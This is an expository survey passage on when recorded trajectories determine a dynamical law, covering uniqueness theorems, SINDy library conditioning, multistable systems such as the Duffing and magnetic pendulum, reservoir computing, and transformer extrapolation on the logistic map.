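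## Whether the data allow only one law: an oscillator and the Lorenz-96 model

A search for equations can fail because several laws fit the recording equally well, and then a better search algorithm would not help. The harmonic oscillator from the pendulum section is an example. Its equations are

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −x.

Compare them with

dx/dt = y + x(1 − r²),  dy/dt = −x + y(1 − r²),

where r is the distance from the origin. On the circle r = 1 the extra terms are zero, so both laws carry a state round the circle at the same speed. Someone who records an oscillator of amplitude 1 and fits the second law gets no error at all, and the forecast stays exact forever.

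Away from the circle, the laws disagree. The oscillator keeps whatever amplitude it starts with. Under the second law the amplitude changes at the rate dr/dt = r(1 − r²), which gives

r(t) = 1/√(1 + (1/r₀² − 1)e^(−2t)).

The amplitude starts at r₀ = 0.5, drifts to 0.84 at time 1 and 0.97 at time 2, and then approaches 1. The true amplitude stays at 0.5.

A later-time test may even favour the false law. Suppose a small measurement error makes the forecast start at r = 1.01. Under the true equations the amplitude stays 1% too large forever, while under the false ones the error shrinks about sevenfold per unit of time.

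A Hamiltonian network could not learn this false law, because the law has no conserved energy. But it could learn another false law, given by Shumaylov and colleagues: dx/dt = yr², dy/dt = −xr². Every circle is still an orbit, and the motion on r = 1 is unchanged, but at amplitude 0.5 each cycle takes four times as long as it should.

### When a trajectory determines its law

Shumaylov and colleagues call a vector field discoverable within a class of functions if it is the only member of the class that fits some finite set of its trajectories. The trajectories are exact and can be infinitely long. The definition lets the researcher choose the best trajectories, which someone with an existing recording cannot do.

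If two vector fields fit the same trajectory, their difference is zero everywhere on it. The law is therefore unique if the only function in the class that is zero on the whole trajectory is the zero function. A set of states with this property is called a set of uniqueness for the class. The circle r = 1 is not a set of uniqueness for polynomials, because 1 − r² is zero on the circle and nonzero elsewhere.

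When the law can be any continuous function, a trajectory determines it if and only if the trajectory comes arbitrarily close to every state. If it missed a small ball, one could change the vector field inside the ball without affecting the trajectory. A system that is chaotic throughout its state space has a trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to every state, so a single run determines its law. Conversely, if one run determines the law, the system must be topologically transitive, which means that some states in any region eventually reach any other region. If several runs are necessary, the state space divides into cells, and each run explores one of them.

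This theorem requires less than chaos, despite the paper's subtitle, *Discovery Requires Chaos*. The proof doesn't use sensitivity to the starting state, which is also part of chaos. For example, motion on a torus that combines two frequencies in an irrational ratio isn't chaotic, but it comes arbitrarily close to every point of the torus, so one run determines a continuous law there.

### The Lorenz attractor

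A Lorenz trajectory settles onto thin wings and misses most of the state space, so many continuous vector fields fit it. To get a unique answer, Shumaylov and colleagues restrict the search to analytic functions, such as polynomials, sines and exponentials. An analytic function equals a convergent power series around every point. Its values in any small ball determine its values everywhere, so adding a local bump would make it non-analytic.

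A nonzero analytic function can be zero on a curve or a surface, but in a space of d dimensions, the set where it is zero has dimension at most d − 1. An attractor with a larger dimension can't fit inside such a set, so a trajectory that comes arbitrarily close to every point of the attractor determines the law. For the Lorenz system, the attractor's dimension must exceed 2, and the estimate given earlier was about 2.06. Two earlier theorems together prove that it does exceed 2. One shows that the attractor of the geometric Lorenz flow, an idealised version of the system, has a dimension above 2, and the other shows that the Lorenz equations produce such a flow. An exact Lorenz trajectory therefore fits only one analytic vector field.

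The margin of 0.06 comes from the closely packed layers within the wings. If the whole attractor lay on a single analytic surface, infinitely many analytic laws would fit. A measured trajectory barely resolves the layers, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a real recording of the settled motion is enough to determine the law.

A run that starts outside the attractor contains more information. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that almost every trajectory approaching an attractor determines the law if the attractor's dimension exceeds d − 2. For the Lorenz system, this means the dimension must exceed 1 rather than 2, which it does by a comfortable margin.

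The theorem also covers non-chaotic systems. The false oscillator law's attractor is a closed loop, which has dimension 1 in a two-dimensional space, so a run from r = 0.5 determines the law. The run spirals towards the circle, and every ray from the origin crosses the spiral at infinitely many points that accumulate at r = 1. A nonzero analytic function on a line can't have zeros that accumulate in this way, so any analytic function that is zero on the spiral is zero everywhere. The paper uses the same argument for a damped oscillator that spirals to rest. But the argument relies on infinite precision. Each lap brings the false law's spiral about 290,000 times closer to the circle, so after one lap a real instrument would record only the circle.

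### Conserved quantities

The true oscillator is harder to identify than the false law because it conserves r². If a system conserves an analytic quantity G, which has the value c during a run, then G − c is zero along the run but not everywhere. Adding G − c times any analytic vector field to the true law therefore leaves the fit unchanged. The false law at the start of the section adds (1 − r²) times the vector (x, y). If there is also a run of amplitude 2, adding (1 − r²)(4 − r²) times the same vector gives a law that fits both runs. Each further run requires only one more factor, so no finite number of runs determines the law among all analytic ones.

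Chaos does not remove this problem. A frictionless double pendulum can move chaotically but conserves its energy, so the theorem does not cover it. Shumaylov and colleagues nevertheless illustrate the benefits of chaos with a picture of a double pendulum, though they explain in an appendix that such systems are chaotic only in certain cross-sections of their state space.

Knowing a conservation law can make the answer unique again, but the energy alone is not enough, because the law with the radius-dependent speed conserves it too. The paper's stronger constraint for the oscillator is that the following expression is at its minimum of zero:

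H = ½(x dx/dt + y dy/dt)² + ½((dx/dt)² + (dy/dt)² − x² − y²)².

The first bracket is zero if the velocity is at right angles to the position, and the second is zero if the speed equals r. Only two velocities satisfy both conditions at each state, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. A recorded run shows which one is correct at the states it visits, and because the law is analytic, this determines the direction everywhere. However, anyone who knew this constraint would already know the oscillator's law except for its direction.

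An alternative needs only the right angle, but it restricts the search to vector fields whose Jacobian is skew-symmetric (swapping its rows and columns reverses every sign). In two dimensions, the only such fields are dx/dt = a + by, dy/dt = c − bx, so only three constants remain to be found. The paper describes this restriction as mild, but it excludes even the pendulum. These examples show that prior knowledge can make a law unique, but the knowledge they require almost specifies the law already.

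### The Lorenz-96 experiment

Shumaylov and colleagues also tested how well fitted models predict unseen states as a system becomes chaotic. They used the Lorenz-96 model, which represents a weather variable at points around a circle of latitude:

duᵢ/dt = (uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ₋₂)uᵢ₋₁ − uᵢ + F,  i = 1, …, 40.

The numbering wraps round, so point 40 is next to point 1. The researchers simulated one run for each of 26 equally spaced values of the control parameter, the forcing F, from 3 to 8. Each variable started within 10% of F, and they discarded the first 5,000 time units. They counted the motion as chaotic when the largest Lyapunov exponent exceeded 0.005, which happened at about F = 4.2. They then fitted models to recordings of 30 different lengths, from 100 to 5,000 time units, with a time step of 0.05.

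The model for each rate of change was a weighted sum of products of up to three variables. These products include every term in the true equations, which need products of at most two. The researchers found the weights by ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights. Unlike SINDy, this method does not delete terms with small weights. They tested each model on the rates of change at 300 random states, drawn from a box that extended past the training data by 0.3 times the range of each variable. A model passed if its average relative error was below 10%.

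On the chaotic side of the onset, the error fell below 10% once the recording was long enough. The researchers summarised the necessary length as

T_min ≈ 431 + 782/h,

where h is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. Stronger chaos therefore shortens the recording that the model needs. Just above the onset, h is close to zero and the necessary length grows without limit. By this formula, the longest recording is sufficient only if h exceeds about 0.17. The researchers fitted the formula only to chaotic runs. For periodic runs, the theory predicts ambiguity at any length, because for any closed loop there is a nonzero analytic function that is zero on it.

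The constant 431 may mostly reflect the size of the function library rather than chaos. With 40 variables, there are 12,341 products of up to three variables, counting the constant term, and 431 time units contain only about 8,600 samples. Fitting a full library of that size would require thousands of samples however chaotic the motion was.

The researchers used the same procedure on two other systems. For the three-variable Rössler system, with a stricter threshold of 6%, they obtained T_min ≈ 11 + 2.3/h. The Hénon–Heiles system, a model of a star moving through a galaxy, conserves energy. The error for this system never fell below about 90% at any of 26 energies, with recordings of up to 2,000 units.

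That last failure was partly due to the choice of library, which contained products of up to four variables. The formula for the energy E has terms of at most third order, so the library can express E − c and its product with any one variable. All of these are zero along the run, so the regression cannot determine their weights. The true equations need only terms up to second order, and a library limited to those would exclude all these false terms. One run could then be enough, provided it explored a good part of the states that share its energy.

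### A fixed library changes the answer

The theorems about conserved quantities allow laws of unlimited complexity, whereas a method such as SINDy builds laws from a fixed list of terms. Let φ(x) be the list of candidate terms evaluated at state x, and let M be the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over the states in the recording. If two laws for one rate of change have coefficients that differ by v, their average squared difference on those states is vᵀMv. The recording therefore determines the law if and only if the smallest eigenvalue of M is above zero. If that eigenvalue is zero, some combination of the terms is zero throughout the recording.

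For the oscillator on the circle r = 1, the library 1, x, y gives a matrix M with 1, ½ and ½ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its smallest eigenvalue is ½, so one run determines the law. With second-order terms in the library, the combination x² + y² − 1 is zero along the run, so the smallest eigenvalue drops to zero. A second run of amplitude 2 would make it positive again, even for a third-order library, because any nonzero polynomial that is zero on both circles is at least fourth order.

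Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari (2026), in *The Dynamics of Discoverability*, tested whether discovery with a fixed library requires chaos. Earlier comparisons used different systems, so the equations changed along with the amount of chaos. Gallo and colleagues used one three-variable model of the atmosphere, Lorenz-84, and changed only its forcing. They ran SINDy with all 20 terms up to third order, and PySR, a program that evolves formulas much as Schmidt and Lipson's did. Their score is 1 if the equations have the right terms and coefficients, and falls for every missing, false or inaccurate term. The table shows results for noiseless data.

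| Motion | Largest Lyapunov exponent | Smallest eigenvalue of M | Score, SINDy | Score, PySR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At rest | −0.15 | 0 | at most 0.25 | at most 0.25 |
| Small closed loop | 0 | 0.00006 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Large closed loop | 0 | 0.0016 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |
| Chaotic, five settings | 0.07 to 0.21 | 0.0017 to 0.0050 | at least 0.99 | at least 0.99 |

With about 2,100 samples, both programs recovered the equations from the large loop as well as from the chaotic runs. Stronger chaos did not consistently help. The small loop lacked variety in the states it visited. At rest, the system stays in one state, and SINDy scored zero even when its library contained only the true terms.

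The same researchers found a different result for a five-variable version of Lorenz-96. On both of its closed loops, some combination of the 56 terms in the library was zero to within rounding error. The smallest eigenvalue was positive only in the chaotic runs, and it rose steadily with the strength of the chaos. So chaos helped greatly in narrowing the data to one law for Lorenz-96, although it was unnecessary for the oscillator with the same kind of library.

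### Noise and new starting states

For a fixed library, Shumaylov and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that noise can cause. In simplified form, it is

error ≤ C₁δᵥ + C₂δ + C₃/√T,

where δ is the largest error in a recorded state, δᵥ is the largest rate at which that error changes, and T is the length of the recording. The bound holds with a chosen probability, which affects C₃, for long enough recordings with little enough noise. The researchers assume that the system's motion becomes statistically independent of its past exponentially fast.

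A finite recording gives only an estimate of M, and its random error shrinks as 1/√T, so halving that part of the bound takes a recording four times as long. More data does not reduce the other two parts, which come from noise in the states and in the rates. Inverting M to compute the coefficients magnifies all the errors, and the constants become very large if some combination of terms is nearly zero on the attractor. The bound also requires the noise to change slowly. Independent errors in closely spaced readings give a large δᵥ, which the weak form of SINDy was meant to avoid.

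For infinitely large classes of functions, least squares becomes unstable, so the researchers have to add a penalty like the one in ridge regression. The error in the learned law then falls no faster than the square root of the error in the data.

The small loop in the Lorenz-84 experiment had a positive smallest eigenvalue, so exact data from it allow only one law. Gallo and colleagues confirmed this with SINDy. After they removed its penalty and adjusted its threshold, using their knowledge of the true coefficients, it recovered the equations perfectly from about 30 noiseless samples. The score fell to 0.60 with 2% noise, even with 5,000 samples, and to 0.28 with 5% noise.

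They also show that the number of samples needed to tell two laws apart grows as σ²/D, where σ² is the variance of the errors in the rates and D is the average squared difference between the laws on the recorded states. For the two laws at the start of this section, D is zero on the circle r = 1, so a longer recording there cannot tell them apart, but a run from a new starting state can. Adding an equally long run of amplitude 1.01 raises D to 0.0002. If the second run has amplitude 1.1 instead, D is 0.027, about 130 times larger, and the number of samples needed falls by the same factor.

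Experiments with equation-search programs support this. *LLM-ACES* (2026) compared recordings of one trajectory with recordings from several random starting states, and found that the latter consistently improved both generalisation and extrapolation. In one of its examples, dx/dt = x + 0.1x³, any run in which x changes is enough in theory to determine an analytic law, because x is the only variable and passes through every value in an interval. But while x stays below 0.5, the cubic term contributes less than 2.5% of dx/dt, so a little noise can hide it.

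### Whether training finds the right law

Shumaylov and colleagues note that if the law is unique, any method that fits the data must find it, but this requires a perfect fit within the right class of functions, and neural networks rarely meet both conditions. A ReLU network is continuous but not analytic, and it can form local bumps, so the theorem about the Lorenz attractor doesn't apply to it. A tanh network is analytic, but training leaves it with a small error, and an error that is small along a trajectory can be large elsewhere. Park and colleagues' networks, for example, had small errors on the Lorenz attractor but still gave the wrong long-run behaviour.

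Training can also find the right law when the data allow wrong ones. Cohen-Karlik, Ben David and colleagues (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Temporal Extrapolation*, proved this for a very simple recurrent network. Its internal state s holds d numbers, where d is the width of the network, and it has no nonlinear activation:

sₜ = Asₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ,  ŷₜ = Csₜ.

Here x is the input, ŷ is the output, and training adjusts the matrices A, B and C. The network has to learn the rule y = wx, in which the output depends only on the latest input. It trains on sequences of k inputs and is tested on longer ones.

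After k inputs, the output is CBxₖ + CABxₖ₋₁ + … + CAᵏ⁻¹Bx₁. With unlimited varied data, a perfect fit requires CB = w and CAʲB = 0 for every j from 1 to k − 1. The network works on sequences of any length only if CAʲB = 0 for every larger j as well.

If the training sequences are longer than the width, so that k > d, this follows from the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, which states that a d × d matrix satisfies its own characteristic equation. Aᵈ is therefore a weighted sum of the identity matrix and the powers A, …, Aᵈ⁻¹. Multiplying by A makes Aᵈ⁺¹ a weighted sum of A, …, Aᵈ, so CAᵈ⁺¹B is a weighted sum of CAB, …, CAᵈB. These are all zero after a perfect fit, so CAᵈ⁺¹B is zero too. Repeating the step gives the same result for every higher power of A.

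With shorter sequences, a model that fits the training data perfectly can still fail at later steps. For example, a network of width 3 might pass each input round a ring of three cells and read its output from the first cell. Each input then affects the output immediately and again three steps later. Training sequences of three inputs end before the second effect, but it appears in a sequence of four.

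Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, can avoid such solutions. Cohen-Karlik and colleagues start with C equal to the transpose of B and with a symmetric A, and prove that training preserves both properties. If k is at least 3, a perfect fit then requires

CA²B = (AB)ᵀ(AB) = 0.

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so AB = 0 and all the echoes vanish. In experiments, networks that started without this symmetry also learned to extrapolate. The proofs require a linear network and a rule without memory, so they do not extend to a network learning the Lorenz system.

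### Are chaotic benchmarks too easy?

Shumaylov and colleagues base their warning on the uniqueness theorems: as mentioned in the previous section, chaotic benchmarks can make discovery methods look better than they are. Engineers usually want systems that are not chaotic. A digital twin, for example, is a computer model that tracks a particular machine, which is typically designed to be stable and predictable. Many laws may fit the machine's normal operating data, so a model that fits those data could still fail when the machine enters an unusual state.

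Kaptanoglu and colleagues' benchmark cannot settle the question, because all 70 of its systems were chaotic. Gallo and colleagues' experiments partly support the argument. A benchmark made of their chaotic Lorenz-96 runs would not reveal the ambiguity in the periodic ones, but replacing the chaotic Lorenz-84 runs with the large loop would hardly change the scores on noiseless data.

Periodic systems can also make a method look good, because the wrong equations can still predict them well. When the same researchers removed every true term from SINDy's library, it still predicted later data from two of the five small-loop runs almost perfectly, with an R² of 1.00. Chaotic systems can instead make the right equations easier to find, so a benchmark needs both kinds of system, along with a direct check of the recovered terms or a test on states away from the training trajectories.

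A user with a real recording can compute the smallest eigenvalue of M before searching for equations, without knowing the true law. Gallo and colleagues suggest this as a check that takes little computation, though they have not tested how well it predicts success on its own. A value near zero is a good reason to record another run from a different starting state.

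## Systems with more than one attractor: training in one basin, testing in another

A new starting state is a much harder test when it leads to a different attractor. Some nerve cells, for example, can either rest or fire repeatedly under identical conditions, depending on the state they start in. Durstewitz and colleagues illustrate this with a two-variable model, which tracks the voltage across the cell's membrane and the opening of ion channels. Some starting states lead to a resting point, and the others lead to a closed loop on which the voltage spikes at regular intervals. Researchers call a system with several attractors multistable.

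The boundary between the two basins contains a saddle, another state of rest, which attracts trajectories along some directions and repels them along others. The boundary consists of the states that flow exactly into the saddle. Trajectories never cross, so the cell can't move from one basin to the other unless a disturbance, such as noise, pushes it over the boundary. A recording of a quiet cell may therefore contain no sign that the cell could fire. Durstewitz and colleagues trained a recurrent network on trajectories from both basins, then added noise to the network and to the neuron model. Both eventually switched from rest to firing.

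### A false law that fits one basin exactly

The standard test case is simpler. The Duffing oscillator behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys:

dx/dt = y,  dy/dt = −y/2 + x − x³/10.

The ball comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16, and the saddle lies between them at x = 0. Friction steadily reduces the energy E = y²/2 − x²/2 + x⁴/40, which is zero at the saddle and −2.5 at the bottom of each valley. Once E is negative, the ball is trapped in its valley. A trajectory that ends in the left valley therefore never passes through a state with x > 0 and E < 0.

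Now change the law in that region only, by adding 0.1E²y to dy/dt. The energy there changes at the rate

dE/dt = y²(0.1E² − 0.5),

which is negative when E is above −2.24 and positive when it is below. A ball in the right valley now never comes to rest. It ends up swinging about half a unit to either side of x = 3.16 forever. Every trajectory in the left basin is exactly as before, so no amount of data from that basin can distinguish the two laws. (The added term is not analytic, so the uniqueness results of the previous section would exclude it. A ReLU network has no such restriction.)

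### Measuring the error and defining learnability

Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, treat each basin as a separate domain and define two errors over a set of starting states. For the statistical error, the tester runs the true system and the model from each starting state, computes the Wasserstein distance between the regions they visit, and averages the results. The topological error is the fraction of starting states from which the model fails at least one of three checks:

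- Its Lyapunov exponents have the same signs as the true ones.
- Its largest exponent is within 25% of the true value.
- Its attractor is close to the true one, with no point of either further than a set distance from the other (0.4 for the Duffing oscillator).

The false law above has a largest exponent of zero in the right basin, where the true value is −0.25. The two basins are equally large by symmetry, so the law's topological error over a symmetric grid is 0.5. A model that sent every ball to the left valley would also have a topological error of 0.5, but its statistical error would be roughly 2, compared with roughly 0.2 for the false law.

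Göring and colleagues prove that if a model misses an attractor, both errors are proportional to the volume of that attractor's basin. Missing a rare and dangerous state with a small basin would therefore hardly increase either error.

They call a problem strictly learnable if every model in the chosen class that has zero error on the training basins also has zero error on the others. A single trajectory is enough for methods such as SINDy if the library contains the right terms and the trajectory meets the previous section's condition that the smallest eigenvalue is positive. One of their examples has two closed loops, the outer one being the circle of radius 1. SINDy recovered the system from a trajectory containing the inner loop but not from the circle.

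If the law can be any vector field with continuous derivatives, the problem is not strictly learnable, except in the special case where trajectories in the unseen region mix throughout it. Outside that case, infinitely many laws have no error in the training basins but a substantial error elsewhere, because one can alter the law in the unseen basin as freely as in the Duffing example. The theorem proves that such models exist but not that training will find one, which has to be tested by experiment.

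### What the trained models learned

Göring and colleagues trained each of three kinds of model 50 times on four trajectories from one Duffing basin. They did the same for a three-variable system, related to the Lorenz equations, that has two separate chaotic attractors. They also ran SINDy on both systems.

| System | Model | Trained on one basin | Statistical error when trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
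| Duffing | Recurrent network | Misses the other basin | 0.0014 |
| Duffing | Neural ODE | Misses the other basin | 0.0021 |
| Duffing | Reservoir computer | Misses the other basin | 0.0027 |
| Duffing | SINDy, with cubic terms | Recovers both basins | – |
| Duffing | SINDy, without cubic terms | Correct locally at best | – |
| Two chaotic attractors | Recurrent network | Misses the other basin | 0.064 |
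| Two chaotic attractors | Neural ODE | Misses the other basin, often diverges | 0.133 |
| Two chaotic attractors | Reservoir computer | Misses the other basin | 0.131 |
| Two chaotic attractors | SINDy, with quadratic terms | Recovers both basins | – |

The networks could represent both basins, since they did so when the data covered both. As the amount of training data grew, the recurrent network's errors fell quickly if the data came from both Duffing basins but stayed high if it came from only one, so the amount of data was not the problem.

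A further experiment showed that training can spoil a model that is already correct. The researchers took 20 recurrent networks that had learned both Duffing basins and retrained each one 20 times on data from a single basin. The error in that basin hardly changed, while the error in the other rose about twentyfold. The good solutions were saddle points of the training loss, and removing the second basin's data added directions in which training could move away from them.

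Two other biases make a second attractor harder to learn. With the usual small starting weights, every untrained recurrent network examined had just one attractor, a resting point. Larger starting weights gave more varied behaviour but made the networks almost impossible to train. Solutions that covered both basins also occupied narrower valleys of the loss than solutions that covered one, and gradient descent tends to find wide ones. These explanations concern networks trained by gradient descent, so they can't account for the failure of the reservoir, whose output weights are found in a single step by linear regression.

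Few earlier studies could have revealed any of this. Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers on learning dynamical systems, and only three used an explicitly multistable system.

### A pendulum over three magnets

Zhang and Cornelius (2022), in *Catch-22s of Reservoir Computing*, chose a system with much more complicated basins. An iron bob hangs over three magnets at the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1. Friction eventually brings it to rest over one of them, but it may first wander erratically between all three. For each horizontal direction, the acceleration is

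d²x/dt² = −0.25x − 0.2 dx/dt + Σᵢ (xᵢ − x)/Dᵢ³,

where xᵢ is the position of magnet i and Dᵢ its distance from the bob. The basins interleave in a fractal-like pattern, so a small error in a forecast can send the bob to the wrong magnet.

A standard reservoir computer needs a warm-up, a stretch of true data that sets its internal state before the forecast begins. To make the task as easy as they could, Zhang and Cornelius trained and tuned each reservoir on a single trajectory, then tested whether it could reproduce that trajectory. In their main example, the forecast failed unless the warm-up lasted about six time units. By then the bob had almost lost the energy it needed to escape from its final magnet, so the outcome was practically decided before the forecast began. Doubling the reservoir from 300 to 600 neurons did not help.

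They then turned to next-generation reservoir computing, which has no random network and needs only a few past states to start. It predicts the next state as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + W gₜ,

where gₜ is a list of terms computed from the latest states and W holds weights fitted by regression. The method resembles SINDy, but it keeps all the terms. The choice of terms decided the result.

| Nonlinear terms | Starting states assigned to the right magnet |
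|---|---|
| Polynomials up to fifth order | Only those close to a magnet |
| 1,000 bump-shaped functions at random positions | 53.4% |
| Exact magnetic forces | 98.6% |
| Exact forces, one training trajectory | 85.0% |
| Exact forces, magnets misplaced by up to 0.01 | Below 50% |
| Random guess | 33.3% |

The bump-shaped functions resembled the true forces in shape and width and fitted the training data with an error of only 0.0005. Yet most of their correct predictions were for starts near the magnets, where the outcome is easy to predict. With all three types of term, small one-step errors accumulated until some rollouts ended at the wrong magnet, even when they started from states used in training.

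A misplacement of just 1% of the distance between magnets matters because the forces change very sharply with position. The bob passes only 0.2 above a magnet. Directly over the magnet the sideways pull is zero, but at that height a shift of 0.01 raises it to 0.01/0.2³ = 1.25, about an eighth of the strongest sideways pull the magnet can exert. This sensitivity is partly a property of the pendulum, and a system with gentler forces and simpler basins would tolerate a larger misplacement.

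Gentle forces are not enough, however. Zhang and Cornelius also tested a ring of nine oscillators, each pulled towards its neighbours by a force that depends on the sine of the difference between their phases θ. Models built from polynomial terms did about as well as random guessing, and so did models built from sines and cosines of the individual phases. With the exact terms, accuracy exceeded 99%. A weighted sum of sines and cosines of single phases cannot produce the sine of a difference, because sin(θ₁ − θ₂) equals sin θ₁ cos θ₂ − cos θ₁ sin θ₂, which contains products of those functions.

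Knowing the exact terms still doesn't guarantee a stable model. *How more data can hurt* (2024) gives the method the true pendulum forces and adds training trajectories one at a time. A model that reproduced all three basins accurately can then suddenly start sending every trajectory to infinity.

### Models that found unseen attractors

*Learning unseen coexisting attractors* describes a next-generation reservoir computer that recovered three attractors, two of them chaotic, from a single trajectory. Zhang and Cornelius point out that the true equations contain only quadratic nonlinearities, which were already in the method's list of terms. This result therefore belongs with SINDy's in the earlier table.

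The results of *Learning Beyond Experience* are harder to explain in this way, because its reservoirs had no terms from the true equations. The reservoirs still located the unseen resting point and correctly predicted the outcome from most starting states. The paper used the same Duffing oscillator as Göring and colleagues, but the two experiments differed in many other respects.

| | Göring and colleagues | *Learning Beyond Experience* |
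|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the reservoir | 500 | 75 |
| Training trajectories | 4 | 10 |
| Length of each, in time units | 40 | 5 |
| True observations before each forecast | 1 | 10 |
| Area of starting states in the test | 40 | 400 |
| Fit of the output layer | Plain least squares | Penalty on large weights, slight noise in the data |

The range of starting points used for training mattered most in the later study's tests. When the researchers drew them from a square reaching at least 7 units from the centre, reservoirs trained on one basin did as well as reservoirs trained on both. With a square reaching only 4 units, the model had a false attractor near x = 1.11 instead of the true one at 3.16. If Göring and colleagues drew their training starts from an area as small as their test area, the two studies agree. Göring and colleagues' trajectories were also less informative per sample, because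 the oscillation shrinks to below 1% of its initial size after about 20 time units and the ball barely moves for the rest of the recording.

The energy formula suggests why the range matters. A ball that starts at (10, 10) has an energy of 250, so it rolls across both valleys before settling in one. Data from the left basin therefore surround the right valley. The only region they can never enter is x > 0 with E < 0, which is about 4.5 units wide and 4.5 units tall. Predicting what happens there is closer to filling a gap in the data than to extrapolating beyond them.

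For a continuous law with two variables, the surrounding data restrict what the gap can contain. The number of turns the arrows make in one trip round a closed loop equals the number of ordinary fixed points inside minus the number of saddles. Far from the centre the Duffing arrows make one turn, so a model that has the left resting point and the saddle must have another fixed point, although the data don't determine its position or whether it is stable. A reservoir has more than two variables, so the argument applies only loosely, but a false attractor at 1.11 is the type of mistake one would expect.

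The same study obtained a weaker result on the magnetic pendulum. Given the first two time units of each test trajectory, a reservoir with 2,500 neurons, trained on 100 trajectories that all ended at one magnet, predicted the right magnet for 67% of starting states. Guessing the magnet nearest to the bob at the end of those two units was right 47% of the time. In many settings, reservoirs trained on all three basins did about equally well, so most of the errors seem to come from the intricate basin boundaries rather than from the missing data. Around one unseen magnet, however, the reservoir trained on one basin predicted a small permanent oscillation instead of rest. This was scored as correct because the oscillation stayed within 0.25 of the magnet, but it would have failed Göring and colleagues' comparison of exponents.

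These successes are consistent with the theorem about learnability, which leaves open which law training will find. The researchers suggest that the reservoirs' bias toward simple dynamics, mentioned in the first section, may come from the way penalised regression sets the output weights. Durstewitz and colleagues, reviewing the field in 2026, still describe the general problem as intractable. They see promise in training on related systems first and in building known physics into the model. They also distinguish a partial reconstruction, which has the right dynamics in one basin, from a full one, which has them everywhere.

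### Examining the model's own attractors

A user with data from one basin can at least find out what the model does elsewhere, most simply by starting it from many random states and seeing where it settles. *Multifunctionality in a Reservoir Computer* (2020) did this with 1,000 random starts for a reservoir trained to reproduce two chaotic attractors. The reservoir also had a stable resting point that was in neither set of training data, and a small change in the weighting of the two sets could produce another.

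Random starts can miss a small basin, and they never settle on an unstable state such as a saddle. For networks built from ReLU units one can calculate these states instead, because the network is linear within each region of its state space. Take a network with a single unit:

zₜ₊₁ = 0.5zₜ + max(0, zₜ) − 1.

Below zero the rule is 0.5z − 1, which leaves z = −2 unchanged and attracts nearby values to it. Above zero the rule is 1.5z − 1, which leaves z = 2 unchanged but repels nearby values. Every starting value below 2 therefore converges to −2, and every starting value above 2 grows without bound. Someone whose data lay between −5 and 1 would see excellent forecasts and no sign of this growth, but could find it by solving the two linear equations for the values each rule leaves unchanged.

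A solution counts only if it lies in the region whose rule produced it; otherwise it is virtual. A network with N units can have 2ᴺ regions, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units, which is too many to check one by one. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) describes a search called SCYFI that uses each virtual solution to choose where to look next. Under some conditions, its running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem. The paper also gives a way to find equilibria and closed loops in continuous-time models. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) proves that if the connection matrix has rank R, every fixed point can be found by solving on the order of Nᴿ small systems of equations, or about 10,000 for 100 units and rank 2.

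Once a user has found the saddles, they can use them to find the basin boundaries. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) introduces an algorithm that traces the set of states that flow into a saddle and the set that flow out of it. The states flowing in can form a basin boundary, as they do in the neuron model. If the two sets cross away from the saddle, the network is chaotic.

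All these methods describe the model, which may differ from the system. Applied to the false Duffing law, they would correctly show that the model has a closed loop in the right valley, and the left-basin data would not contradict this. Sometimes basic physics is enough to reject an attractor. For instance, some of Zhang and Cornelius's reservoirs settled into a state where the bob had a constant nonzero velocity, which is impossible for a pendulum at rest. Otherwise, someone has to start the real system in the predicted basin and watch where it goes. For this reason, Göring and colleagues recommend testing a trained model's new predictions by experiment.

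## Past a tipping point: the logistic map and a food chain

The tests with several basins varied only the starting state. A change in a control parameter alters the equations themselves, and past a bifurcation the attractor in the training data may lose its stability or vanish. Ecologists and climate scientists often call such a bifurcation a tipping point. Predicting the motion beyond it is a demanding test, because a model that continues the type of motion in its training data will predict the wrong type.

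### The logistic map

The logistic map is a very simple system with many bifurcations:

xₜ₊₁ = r xₜ(1 − xₜ).

The logistic map is a rough model of a population that breeds once a year, where x is the population as a fraction of the largest possible one and the control parameter r is the growth rate. The table shows how the population changes from x = 0.2 at four growth rates.

| r | First five values | Long-run behaviour |
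|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 0.448, 0.692, 0.596, 0.674, 0.615 | Settles at 0.643 |
| 3.2 | 0.512, 0.800, 0.513, 0.799, 0.513 | Alternates between 0.513 and 0.799 |
| 3.5 | 0.560, 0.862, 0.415, 0.850, 0.446 | Repeats 0.501, 0.875, 0.383, 0.827 |
| 4 | 0.640, 0.922, 0.289, 0.822, 0.585 | Chaotic, never repeats |

The value x = 1 − 1/r maps to itself. Each step multiplies a small displacement from it by the slope of the map at that point, which is 2 − r. At r = 2.8 the slope is −0.8, so the population lands alternately above and below the fixed value, 0.643, a little closer each time. The slope reaches −1 at r = 3, and above that the displacement grows until the population alternates between two values.

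This is the first period doubling. The period doubles again at about r = 3.449, 3.544 and 3.564, and the gaps between doublings shrink by a factor that approaches 4.6692, the Feigenbaum constant. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit below r ≈ 3.57. Beyond that, the motion is chaotic at many values of r, with windows of periodic motion in between. At r = 4, starting values of 0.200 and 0.201 lead to 0.96 and 0.45 after nine steps.

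### A transformer trained below the first doubling

*Learning Chaos Without Seeing Chaos* (2026) describes a small network that reproduced this sequence of doublings after training only on growth rates between 2 and 3, where every population settles at a single value. The network is a transformer with 8,304 adjustable parameters. A transformer processes a sequence of items called tokens and passes information between them through a mechanism called attention. Here the first token holds the growth rate r, the later ones hold the states, and the network learns to predict the next state. The training sequences started from random states between 0.01 and 0.99 and lasted five or six steps on average.

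The researchers then ran rollouts at values of r up to 4 and counted the period doublings with a program rather than by eye. The program first searched the rollouts for changes of period, without using the true locations of the doublings. It then solved for the value of r at which the slopes around the cycle multiply to −1, and checked that the cycle was stable on one side of that value and unstable on the other. By this test, the network had seven doublings, up to period 128.

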